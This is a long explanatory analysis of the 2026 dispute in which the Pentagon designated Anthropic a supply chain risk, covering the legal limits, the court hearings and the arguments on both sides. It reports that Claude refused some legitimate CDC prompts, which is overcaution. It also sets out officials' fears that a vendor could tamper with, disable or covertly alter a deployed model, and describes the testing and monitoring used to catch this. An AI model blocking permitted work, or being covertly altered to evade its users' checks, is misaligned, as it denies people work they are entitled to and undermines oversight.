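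The Department could cancel its contract, the most ordinary of the three options. Anthropic accepted that the Department was entitled to choose another supplier. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, considered cancellation the proper solution and anything beyond it an escalation. But cancellation would also hurt the Department, because Claude was then the only model in use on its classified systems, although xAI had recently signed a deal to bring in its own model, Grok. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official told Axios before the meeting.

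The Department could also label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would affect the work of companies such as Palantir as well as Anthropic's own contract.

The third threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior official told Axios that the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

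It was unclear whether the Defense Production Act allowed this. Requiring a manufacturer to deliver ventilators ahead of other orders changes who gets an existing product and when. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to make a different product, one the company had declined to offer to anyone. A defense consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the Act speeds up the supply of commercially available goods, whereas Claude Gov was custom software already tailored to sensitive government work. The Washington Post reported that experts disagreed on the question. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, told the Post that companies should be very concerned about the threat.

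### The Department's case

The best argument for "all lawful uses" is that private companies, which are not accountable to voters, should not add their own limits on what the military may do. Congress and the courts set those limits, and elected and appointed officials answer for what the military does within them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It adds that a vendor's power to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

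An administration official also made a practical argument, telling Axios that both restrictions had considerable gray area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Possible examples include analysts searching many Americans' records to find a foreign spy network inside the United States, and a weapon whose human supervisor has only two seconds to object. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one Pentagon official said. Military planners told Albergotti they feared discovering in the middle of an operation that they could no longer use a Palantir product because of another company's contract terms.

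On February 26, Parnell wrote on X that the Department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He called the demand "a simple, common-sense request". Officials also said the Department had to obey the law regardless of Anthropic's policy, and that other leading AI companies had accepted the same terms for unclassified work.

Parnell's assurance helps the Department less than it seems to. If the military planned neither use, the restrictions would have barely limited it, and a spokesman's post does not bind the next Secretary as a contract would. The Department has to answer that it objected to the restrictions on principle and because some cases would be unclear, which is consistent with what Hegseth and Michael said in private.

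### Anthropic's refusal

Amodei replied publicly late on February 26, a day before the deadline. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request and gave a different reason for each restriction.

Amodei argued that current AI models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons because they make mistakes that their developers cannot predict, and a mistake in choosing a target could kill civilians or American troops. He added that such weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained soldiers and would need safeguards that do not yet exist. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and did not reject them on principle. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

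One could object that the military tests its own weapons and can judge better than a software company when they are ready. Albergotti compares Anthropic to a fighter jet maker, which would warn the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but would not demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison has some merit, but a jet's limits are much better understood than a language model's, and Anthropic was asking to withhold its product from one use, not to supervise pilots.

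Amodei argued that the law on surveillance has a gap. Under current rules, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and in the past nobody had enough analysts to piece together the records of a whole population, but a capable AI model can do so "automatically and at massive scale". This was a direct reply to the Department's promise to obey the law, because a contract for "all lawful uses" would allow surveillance that the law does not yet prohibit.

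It is the stronger of Amodei's two arguments, but it does not show that Anthropic should be the one to close the gap. Albergotti cites an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, arguing that Congress should set the rules for military AI rather than leave them to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". Anthropic could fairly answer that Congress had not done so and a seller is free to decline a sale in the meantime.

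Amodei also wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and promised a smooth transition if it chose another supplier. According to Anthropic's brief, the company never asked for a role in approving military operations. It could not have enforced one during an operation, because it has no access to Claude once a partner has deployed the model on the Department's systems and cannot see how the military uses it. Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests every version before accepting it.

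In response, Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026) and accused him of wanting to control the military himself.

### Whether the threats contradicted each other

In his statement, Amodei called the supply chain label and the Defense Production Act threat "inherently contradictory: one labels us a security risk; the other labels Claude as essential", which is partly right.

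Part of the answer depends on whether the Department meant to use one measure or both. Axios and Anthropic's brief describe them as alternatives, but a senior official told Albergotti that Hegseth would invoke the Act and that Anthropic would also get the label. The Department could threaten two incompatible measures as long as it had to carry out only one. Imposing both at once would have meant ordering Anthropic to supply Claude while barring it from the supply chain. To use both, the Department would have had to compel Anthropic to provide Claude until a replacement was ready, then exclude the company.

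A product can be both essential and risky. A hospital with only one oxygen supplier has good reason to worry about that supplier because it cannot do without the oxygen. Michael made a version of this argument on a podcast in March. According to Fortune (2026), he called Claude "deeply embedded" in the Department, said he wanted several vendors on identical terms because he needed "redundancy", and worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model".

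The contradiction is more serious if the risk is the one the two statutes describe, which is sabotage or similar tampering. An official who feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude would be unlikely to force its engineers to rebuild the model and then install the result on classified networks, because compulsion would give them more of a motive to tamper. Anthropic said in its brief that the Department never raised a concern about technical disruption during the months of negotiation. That concern later became central to the memorandum Michael wrote to justify the designation. The threat to use the Defense Production Act therefore suggests that, as of February 24, the Department was mainly worried about Anthropic's terms and thought it could safely use Claude if the company dropped them.

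## Hegseth's February 27 announcement and the limits of the law behind it

On Friday, February 27, before Hegseth's 5:01 p.m. deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He posted the message at 3:47 p.m. on Truth Social, his social media platform. Hegseth posted his own message on X a little over an hour later, and neither man cited a law.

### Trump's order to all federal agencies

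Trump ordered "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's products and wrote that the government "will not do business with them again". He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase the products out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. He did not mention supply chain risk or the business of private contractors.

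Trump's order went well beyond the military dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she wrote that even the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website under the president's order.

Agencies began complying the same day. According to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The General Services Administration removed Anthropic from USAi.gov, its AI platform for agencies, and, Venable reported, from its catalog contracts. The Treasury followed on Monday, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear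 weapons issued stop-work orders.

Endrias and Rozenshtein found no apparent statutory basis for any of this. Section 3252 covers only the Department's purchases, and the government had apparently not begun the process that the 2018 Act requires for a government-wide exclusion. Even without a statute, a president has some constitutional authority over how agencies run themselves. Lin later rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded that authority, but she ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out his order.

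### The text of Hegseth's post

Most of Hegseth's post is about Anthropic's attitude. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", "duplicity" and "defective altruism". The last phrase is a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He did not accuse the company of tampering with Claude or planning to, though tampering is the danger that both supply chain statutes describe.

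Near the end he wrote that he was "directing" his department to give Anthropic the supply chain label. Taken literally, this told his staff to prepare a designation, but many readers took it as the designation itself. By 5:31 p.m. Washington time, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) was reporting that the Pentagon had "declared" Anthropic a risk. Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) noted that nobody knew whether a legal designation would follow or whether the post was a negotiating tactic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on the Tuesday after the post.

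Hegseth's next sentence caused the most alarm. He wrote that, "effective immediately", no company working with the military as a "contractor, supplier, or partner" could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it puts pressure on a company through the firms that deal with it.

"Any commercial activity" includes selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it. Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors, and they also rent Anthropic the computers on which it trains and runs Claude. Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, called the ban "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" because neither company could go on hosting it. Hegseth did not define "partner" or set a penalty. Unlike Congress in its Huawei ban, he also offered no way to apply for an exception.

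Hegseth was more lenient with his own department, which Anthropic would keep serving for up to six months to allow "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". The law firm Wiley noted that this appeared to conflict with the rest of the announcement. The military got Claude mainly through Palantir and Amazon, which could not deliver it without doing business with Anthropic, so an immediate ban on such business would have cut off the service Hegseth wanted to continue. He presumably meant to exempt the Department's own work during the transition, but he did not include that exemption in the announcement.

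The six-month handover also weakened the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's post. A defense official confirmed to Defense One that parts of Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in that campaign. The official said a command that had spent hundreds of hours training with one model would get worse results from a new one. That is a sensible reason for a slow handover, since a buyer may have to keep using a supplier it distrusts until it finds another. But continued use is harder to reconcile with a fear that the supplier might sabotage the product at any moment.

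The post ended with "This decision is final." But both statutes require consultation and written findings before any decision. The government later argued that the post was only an instruction to begin this process. Lin considered it a "close call" whether the order to designate was itself a final decision, and left the question open.

### Anthropic's reply and OpenAI's agreement

Anthropic responded that evening that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*, the company called the designation "legally unsound" and a dangerous precedent for other American firms negotiating with the government. It said it had heard nothing directly from the Department or the White House about the state of the talks, and that it would challenge any designation in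 court.

Anthropic also tried to reassure its customers. It guessed that Hegseth was relying on section 3252 and wrote that a designation under that section could affect the use of Claude only in Department contracts, not in contractors' work for other customers. The Department did use section 3252, but it also used section 4713 the following week. The government's lawyers accepted Anthropic's view on contractors' other work within a month.

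Within a day, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to put its models on the Department's classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI then listed three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. It asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Altman also called the action against Anthropic an "extremely scary precedent".

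OpenAI relied partly on technical arrangements to enforce these limits. It kept control of its safety filters, had its own security-cleared staff involved and supplied its models only through the cloud. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, argued that an autonomous weapon has to run its software on board, so a cloud-only model could not be built directly into one. Such a model could still be used in other ways that might worry critics, such as choosing targets for someone else to hit.

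The Department's case against Anthropic would look much weaker if it had accepted from OpenAI what it refused from Anthropic, but OpenAI's terms may have been quite different. A Trump administration official said OpenAI's agreement "flows from the touchstone of 'all lawful use'", and the technology news site The Verge called the deal "much softer" than Anthropic's. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt pointed out that its limits on surveillance depended on the government's own legal definitions, including an executive order he considers one of the largest loopholes for collecting Americans' communications. In a February 27 memo to his staff, which the technology news outlet The Information later published, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater".

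Endrias and Rozenshtein explain that the details of OpenAI's limits matter legally. If those limits only restate laws and policies that the government can change, the Department can fairly distinguish OpenAI, whose restrictions it controls, from Anthropic, whose restrictions it cannot override. If the limits are comparable to Anthropic's, the government punished one company for terms it accepted from a competitor.

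The Department's position became less clear within days. After public criticism, it and OpenAI added a clause to their agreement against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by analyzing data bought from brokers. On February 26, Amodei had described the gap in the law that allows such purchases. The Department thus appears to have accepted a limit on surveillance stricter than current law, although the clause covers only intentional use. There is no sign of a similar change on weapons.

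### The argument that the post exceeded the law

Lawyers began to object over the weekend. By Monday, March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein had published the fullest version of their argument in Lawfare. They started with the short list of procurement actions that section 3252 allows. Neither that list nor the slightly longer one in section 4713 includes anything resembling an order to stop doing business with someone.

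The power over subcontracts comes closest to what Hegseth announced, because it lets the Department tell one private company not to hire another. But it applies only to purchases the statute covers. The Secretary can tell Palantir to leave Anthropic out of a battlefield intelligence system because the Department is paying for that system and is entitled to decide what goes into it.

Neither statute gives Hegseth authority over what Palantir buys for its own offices or sells to a hospital. Anthony Kuhn, a managing partner at the law firm Tully Rinckey, told Defense One that Hegseth had no authority under section 3252 to bar private companies from working with one another. Venable compared the post to Part B of section 889, the Huawei ban, but Congress wrote that rule explicitly, and Venable knew of no precedent in procurement law for a ban like Hegseth's.

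Even the lawful actions require findings first, and on February 27 the Secretary had apparently made none. Endrias and Rozenshtein could only infer this from the three days between Hegseth's meeting with Amodei and the post, but the government's own records later confirmed it. According to the August ruling, every record offered in support of the designation dated from March 2 or later, except for a vendor's preliminary background report from February 26, which did not provide evidence of the risks the Department later cited. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the Department could probably fix such procedural defects by completing the paperwork afterward. That would not make the ban on commercial activity lawful, because neither statute authorizes such a ban, whatever the Department finds.

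They also argued that if the Department disliked Anthropic's terms, Hegseth had a much simpler remedy, which was to decline to renew the contract and hire a competitor. Skipping that option made it harder for him to show that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

A Department official who evaluates supply chain threats told Defense One that there was "no evidence of supply-chain risk" from Anthropic's model and called the designation "ideologically driven". The official spoke anonymously and may not have seen everything the Secretary saw, but the remark is consistent with the lack of earlier records.

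People who sided with Hegseth generally defended his view of Anthropic rather than his legal authority. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had recently signed its own deal for classified work, wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization". Endrias and Rozenshtein themselves made a better case for the government. They wrote that a supplier that can restrict how the military uses its product during an operation creates a single point of failure, and that commanders may reasonably see this as a weakness in the supply chain whatever the supplier intends. This is a good reason to keep Anthropic out of military systems, but not to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer questions from airlines.

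The Department did not try to defend the ban in court on any ground. It could have argued that the government is free to choose its suppliers, as the Supreme Court recognized in broad terms in 1940, and that Hegseth was only announcing what sort of contractor the Department preferred. But other statutes and regulations limit that freedom and set out procedures for excluding a firm. It is also hard to describe a rule as a preference when it shuts out thousands of companies because of an unrelated business relationship.

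### One contractor, three uses of Claude

A hypothetical engineering company does about half its business with the Department. It has built Claude into an intelligence system it runs for the Department on a classified network. Its programmers also write software for a Department project using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, under an ordinary commercial license. A separate part of the business uses a Claude-based chatbot to answer private customers' questions.

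| Use of Claude | Does Hegseth's post bar it? | Could section 3252 bar it? | Could section 4713 bar it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the Department's intelligence system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As a tool for writing the Department's software | Yes | Not through the March designation, according to the government | Unclear |
| In the chatbot for private customers | Yes | No | No |

The law clearly applies to the intelligence system, because it is a national security system and Claude is part of what the Department is buying. If the Secretary makes the required findings, the Department can direct the company to remove Claude.

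The coding tool is a harder case because Claude helps to make the product without being part of it. The Department's procurement rules, as Lin quotes them, cover equipment that a contract requires the contractor to use, but not equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally. A license that programmers could replace with a competitor's seems incidental. The government's lawyer agreed in court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code to write software, even for a national security system. He added that the Department could decide it did not want contractors to do so, but it would have to use some other authority.

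That concession did not address section 4713, which covers a much wider range of technology. The Department might argue that the section covers a coding tool. The contractor could answer that the Department is buying finished software, not the tool, and that a standard license does not make Anthropic a subcontractor.

Neither statute gives the Department any control over the chatbot, since the Department is not buying it and no military system depends on it. Lin used the same example in March to show how far Hegseth had gone. Under the announcement, a company with a Claude chatbot for its customers could not be a defense contractor. The difference between the post and the law affects half of this company's business. It would have to remove Claude everywhere to obey the post, but from only one system to obey a valid section 3252 designation.

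### What the government's lawyers conceded

The government abandoned the wider reading at the first full hearing in California, on March 24. Lin asked Eric Hamilton, the Justice Department lawyer, what law allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial activity with Anthropic. Hamilton replied that he knew of no authority to "categorically bar" contractors from using a supplier's products in work for other customers, as Good Morning America reported. He agreed that Hegseth's sentence forbidding such activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and said any obligations on contractors came through the formal designation.

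Lin's surprised response gave Law&Crime's *'I find that pretty surprising'* (2026) its headline. When she asked why Hegseth would publish something that had no legal effect and did not reflect what the Department was about to do, Hamilton answered, "I don't know." He then suggested that the administration was committed to transparency and had been announcing the action it would take next. That explains the order to designate, which the Department did carry out, but not the ban, which Hegseth described as already in force.

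Wiley lists three points on which the government's briefs and its lawyer at the hearing limited the reach of section 3252 and the directives:

- The designation applies only where Anthropic is a formal subcontractor to a Department prime contractor on a particular project.
- Contractors may use Claude in work for other customers, including other federal agencies.
- Contractors may use Claude under a general license to write software, even for a national security system.

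Hamilton also said the Department did not intend to end anyone's contract over separate business with Anthropic. But when Lin asked the government to agree to a court order against the ban, it refused. Hamilton said the Department was "continuing to assess the situation" and would "take action as needed". According to All Rise News' *Judge seems to doubt Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic is legal*, Lin questioned whether the government was disclaiming the ban to avoid a ruling against it. Her suspicion was reasonable, because a party with neither the power nor a plan to do something usually loses little by promising not to do it.

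Two days later the judge blocked the ban anyway, along with Trump's order and the section 3252 designation. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) still allowed the Department to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

The government repeated its concession at a hearing on July 30, which Parloff (2026) summarized live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow, now arguing for the Justice Department, told Lin that the secondary boycott was "no longer in case" and that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement actions in the statute. Michael Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, replied that the post was still up for every contractor to read. Harlow suggested that the court could send the matter back to Hegseth, who had announced the boycott five months earlier, to clarify whether it existed.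 The Department had still not withdrawn the post when Lin ruled on August 27 that the ban was unlawful.

Apart from the ban, the announcement contained an instruction to prepare a designation, a plan to stop using Claude within six months, and Hegseth's reasons. The instruction led to the formal determination of March 3. The Department was entitled to stop using Claude, as Anthropic agreed, and Harlow told Lin in July that the Department expected to finish the phase-out by September 30. In the California case, Anthropic used Hegseth's stated reasons as evidence that he wanted to punish the company for its public statements.

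### Why a post without legal force could drive customers away

Hamilton's concession came 25 days after the post, in a San Francisco courtroom. Until then, contractors had little guidance except the Secretary's post, which IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Calls Hegseth Directive 'Troubling' In Anthropic Case* says had millions of views. Reporters often took him literally at first. Axios reported that the label would make every company that wanted military business "cut ties" with Anthropic. Major law firms told clients to audit their use of Anthropic's products at once and prepare alternatives. This was sensible advice even from a lawyer who doubted the ban was legal, because preparing a substitute cost little and the Department might act before a court could stop it.

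Even without a valid order, the Department could also have hurt contractors that ignored the post. As Lin pointed out in August, it has wide discretion over whom it hires and could have enforced the ban "by quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with firms that kept working with Anthropic. A firm passed over this way might never learn why, and would have trouble proving the reason in court.

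A contractor could replace Claude with a competing model, with some expense and delay, but keeping Claude risked its relationship with a customer that might provide most of its revenue. Even if its lawyers put the chance of retaliation at only a few percent, dropping Claude could be the cheaper choice. A contractor could reach this conclusion while still believing that Anthropic would win in court.

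Others were unsure what they had to give up. Small developers told the court they did not know whether they could use open source libraries that might contain code written by Claude. Trade associations asked whether the Department would reject products already on sale that included such code, and whether their members could still host Claude for commercial customers with no connection to defense. The post did not answer these questions, and a cautious firm would tend to choose the broadest interpretation.

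Anthropic gave the court evidence that customers did react. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about working with the company. Three deals close to signing, worth over $180 million in total, fell through. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the military. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions. These figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing harm, but the government did not rebut them. They combine the effects of Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the formal designation, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the post alone. The Food and Drug Administration contract,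 for instance, fell under Trump's order to all agencies.

Kuhn told Defense One that Anthropic might sue contractors that cut ties with it, as well as the Department, and that under some legal rules each defendant can be liable for the whole loss. He said this would depend on where Anthropic sued and on other circumstances. Most contractors probably feared the Secretary of Defense's anger more than a lawsuit from a supplier.

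Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School, thought the damage would extend to companies with no connection to Anthropic. She told Defense One that she did not know how any company could make a major move if the government kept trying "outlandish legal theories" to inflict the most harm it could. A technology firm deciding whether to sell to the Pentagon now had to consider what might happen to the rest of its business if negotiations went badly, even if it expected to win in court afterward.

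## The formal designation of March 3 to 6

Hegseth told the Department to designate Anthropic in a post on Friday, February 27, and officials prepared most of the paperwork in the next two working days. Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with the company, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated Monday, March 2. On Tuesday Hegseth signed two determinations, one under each statute. Anthropic received two notices on Wednesday, and the Department publicly confirmed the designation on Thursday. On Friday, March 6, the Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products.

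### The documents and the two statutes

| Date | Document | Statute | When Anthropic received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Michael's memorandum on the risk | both | after it sued; in the Washington case, March 19 |
| March 3 | joint recommendation and determination | section 3252 | after it sued on March 9 |
| March 3 | joint recommendation and determination | section 4713 | March 19 |
| March 3 | notice to Anthropic | section 3252 | March 4 |
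| March 3 | notice to Anthropic | section 4713 | March 4 |
| about March 3 | letters to Congress | apparently both | not addressed to Anthropic |
| March 6 | order to remove Anthropic's products | in the records of both cases | not addressed to Anthropic |

The two notices differ mainly in scope. In the section 3252 notice, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, Hegseth wrote that using Anthropic's products in the Department's "covered systems" presented a supply chain risk. This wording limits the exclusion to national security systems. In the section 4713 notice, according to Anthropic's brief, he applied every procurement action the section allows to all of the company's covered products and services. Both notices took effect immediately, and according to Mayer Brown (2026) they extend to all of Anthropic's affiliates. The section 3252 notice set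 no end date and gave the company thirty days to appeal.

Anthropic did not learn the Department's reasons from either notice. It still had not seen them on March 11, when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation. On March 19, a few hours before the government's response to that request was due, Anthropic received the documents containing the reasons in that case: Hegseth's determination, the joint recommendation and Michael's memorandum.

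The determination showed that Hegseth had relied on the urgency exception, which he had not mentioned in the notice. He needed the exception because he had not given Anthropic the thirty days to respond that section 4713 normally requires. His only explanation was a sentence stating that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power, which repeated the statute's wording without identifying the interest.

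The section 3252 papers had a different weakness, the source of their risk analysis. Congress had removed that section's requirement for an intelligence risk assessment in 2024, but the Department's procurement rules still called for one from the under secretary responsible for intelligence. The joint recommendation attributed the risk analysis to the chief information officer, but the attached analysis was Michael's. Michael later told the California court that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job of assessing AI suppliers. His research and engineering staff may well have known more about language models than the intelligence staff did. But he had been bargaining with Anthropic since December, so he was assessing his opponent in the dispute.

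Michael's memorandum appears to have served for both designations, though he wrote it with section 3252 in mind, citing that section's definition of supply chain risk and arguing that Anthropic's terms met it. Anthropic quotes a passage from the section 4713 record that uses the phrase "otherwise degrade", which comes from section 3252. The officials who signed the section 4713 recommendation, however, used section 4713's own wording when they warned that Claude might be "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic.

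### The public statement, the letters and the 180-day order

On March 2, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memorandum. On the morning of March 4, before the notices arrived, he sent Amodei revised contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time.

The government told the California court that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted its terms. That explains the email, since negotiators often prepare for failure while hoping for a deal. But it makes the memorandum less convincing, because a signed contract would not stop a supplier that intended sabotage.

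The Department announced the designation the next day. A senior defense official said Anthropic's leaders had been told it was "effective immediately", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, quote a Pentagon statement that the dispute was about "one fundamental principle", the military's ability to use technology for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". In the passages they quote, the Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of tampering with Claude or planning to.

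Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported that Hegseth also sent letters to House and Senate leaders and to several committees, including appropriations, armed services and intelligence. Hegseth wrote that he had relied partly on a risk analysis and on senior staff, who believed Anthropic's restrictions introduced national security risks. Only section 4713 requires notice to the party leaders, so at least some of these letters probably concerned that designation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, called the decision "a dangerous misuse of a tool meant to address adversary-controlled technology".

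The chief information officer then told the whole Department to stop using Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the September ruling. The order, which the California court dates March 5, set a deadline in early September. Staff had to take the products off all systems and networks and remove Anthropic from lists of approved products and vendors. Contracting officers had to write the restriction into current and future contracts. The Department also canceled its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

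The order covered every Department system, but section 3252 applies only to national security systems. The Department therefore needed section 4713, or its ordinary control over its own computers, to justify covering its other systems.

### Michael's account of a growing risk

Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to "an unacceptable national security threat" during the talks. In his account, the risk grew as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations, and turned hostile "through the press", and as its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an active operation, the Maduro raid. All of these concern what Anthropic said or asked for. Michael did not report any tampering, and the government did not claim that a later audit of Anthropic's software had found any.

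He argued that by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" in its contracts, Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto". Anthropic replied that its usage policy is only a contractual promise, which it cannot enforce on the Department's systems. If an officer used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the Department would be breaking a contract, but nobody at Anthropic would know at the time. Anthropic also offered to state in the contract that it had no veto.

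The claim about an approval role goes back to a meeting on December 4, 2025. In a court declaration dated March 24, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic denies asking for such a role. Even on Michael's account, "veto" is a strong word for a clause that the company could not enforce during an operation. Still, a contract constrains people who intend to honor it, and a military lawyer would be unlikely to advise a commander to ignore one. The Department had a fair reason to dislike the clause, but that does not show a risk of sabotage.

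### Kill switches and model updates

Michael's technical argument was that Anthropic could change Claude. Bot Mutiny quotes him on the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Guardrails are limits on what a model will do, and weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He wrote that the questions about the Maduro raid had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

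Anthropic responds that the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. For classified work, however, Anthropic hands over the model to the Department or a prime contractor, and it runs inside a secure government system. Anthropic states in its brief that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" there, and that its staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

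To update Claude, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, whereas a vendor of ordinary software can patch a program already in use. The cloud provider and the Department then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with a baseline and with human responses. The old model stays unchanged unless the Department approves the new one, which then replaces it entirely. Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but Anthropic says a deployed model is static.

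On March 17 Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but in his declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Department's "true concern". In the Washington case, however, Michael argued that Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery. The company answered that its engineers would work on a deployed model only with the Department's permission and supervision.

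The remaining concern is the next version of Claude, since Anthropic shapes each model before delivery. The D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles and blocks specific tasks, such as making biological weapons. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has legitimate reasons to study dangerous diseases. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence of any intent to sabotage, but Anthropic's safeguards did interfere with government work.

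Testing reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try. Michael wrote that the opacity of AI models makes a harmful change hard to detect, and Anthropic replied that all large language models are opaque, so a competitor's model would carry the same risk. Both points have merit. The Department could refuse a suspicious new version and keep the old one, but not indefinitely. The D.C. Circuit later remarked that the Department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

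### Trust and conduct "through the press"

If any developer could hide something in a model, the Department needed a reason to fear Anthropic more than the others. Michael mainly cited the company's behavior. He wrote that Anthropic had used good-faith negotiations for its own public relations, and he cited public statements by Amodei and others as reasons for distrust. The Department also pointed to the foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, but many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals.

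Anthropic responded that a company planning sabotage would have accepted the Department's terms and quietly kept its access. Michael also weakened his own example of the raid by writing in his memorandum that the existing terms of service clearly permitted that use of Claude.

A company's criticism in a newspaper is weak evidence that it would corrupt its own product, and Department officials had been talking to reporters about Anthropic since mid-February. A buyer can still learn something about a supplier from how it behaves in an argument, and an official who expects to depend on a company in wartime may reasonably want one that keeps disagreements private. But Michael gave Anthropic evidence of retaliation by listing public statements among his reasons, and the California judge relied heavily on that evidence.

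### The finding on less intrusive measures

Hegseth stated in his section 3252 determination, as the law requires, that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available", and he repeated the phrase in the notice and in the letters to Congress. The California court found nothing in the record about which measures the Department had considered. In his March 17 declaration, Michael said only that the Department had considered whether something short of exclusion and removal could reduce the risk. Hegseth's six identical letters to Congress in the California record do not discuss any less intrusive measures either, although section 3252 requires them to. Congress did not ask for more information.

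Anthropic listed several options besides ending its contract. The Department could have kept Claude out of systems that might involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, set acceptance criteria for new models, or restricted particular uses in its contracts with other firms. If the main danger was a corrupted update, the Department could also have stopped accepting new versions while it looked for another supplier.

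The government's better reply was that declining to renew Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the products that Palantir and others supply, and that negotiating with every prime contractor could take a long time. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning when it wrote that Hegseth had chosen a "clean break" over a detailed inquiry into each use. This is a plausible reason for rejecting narrower measures, but Michael did not mention the problem of subcontractors in his memorandum, and the government produced no record from early March of Hegseth weighing it.

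### Six more months of Claude

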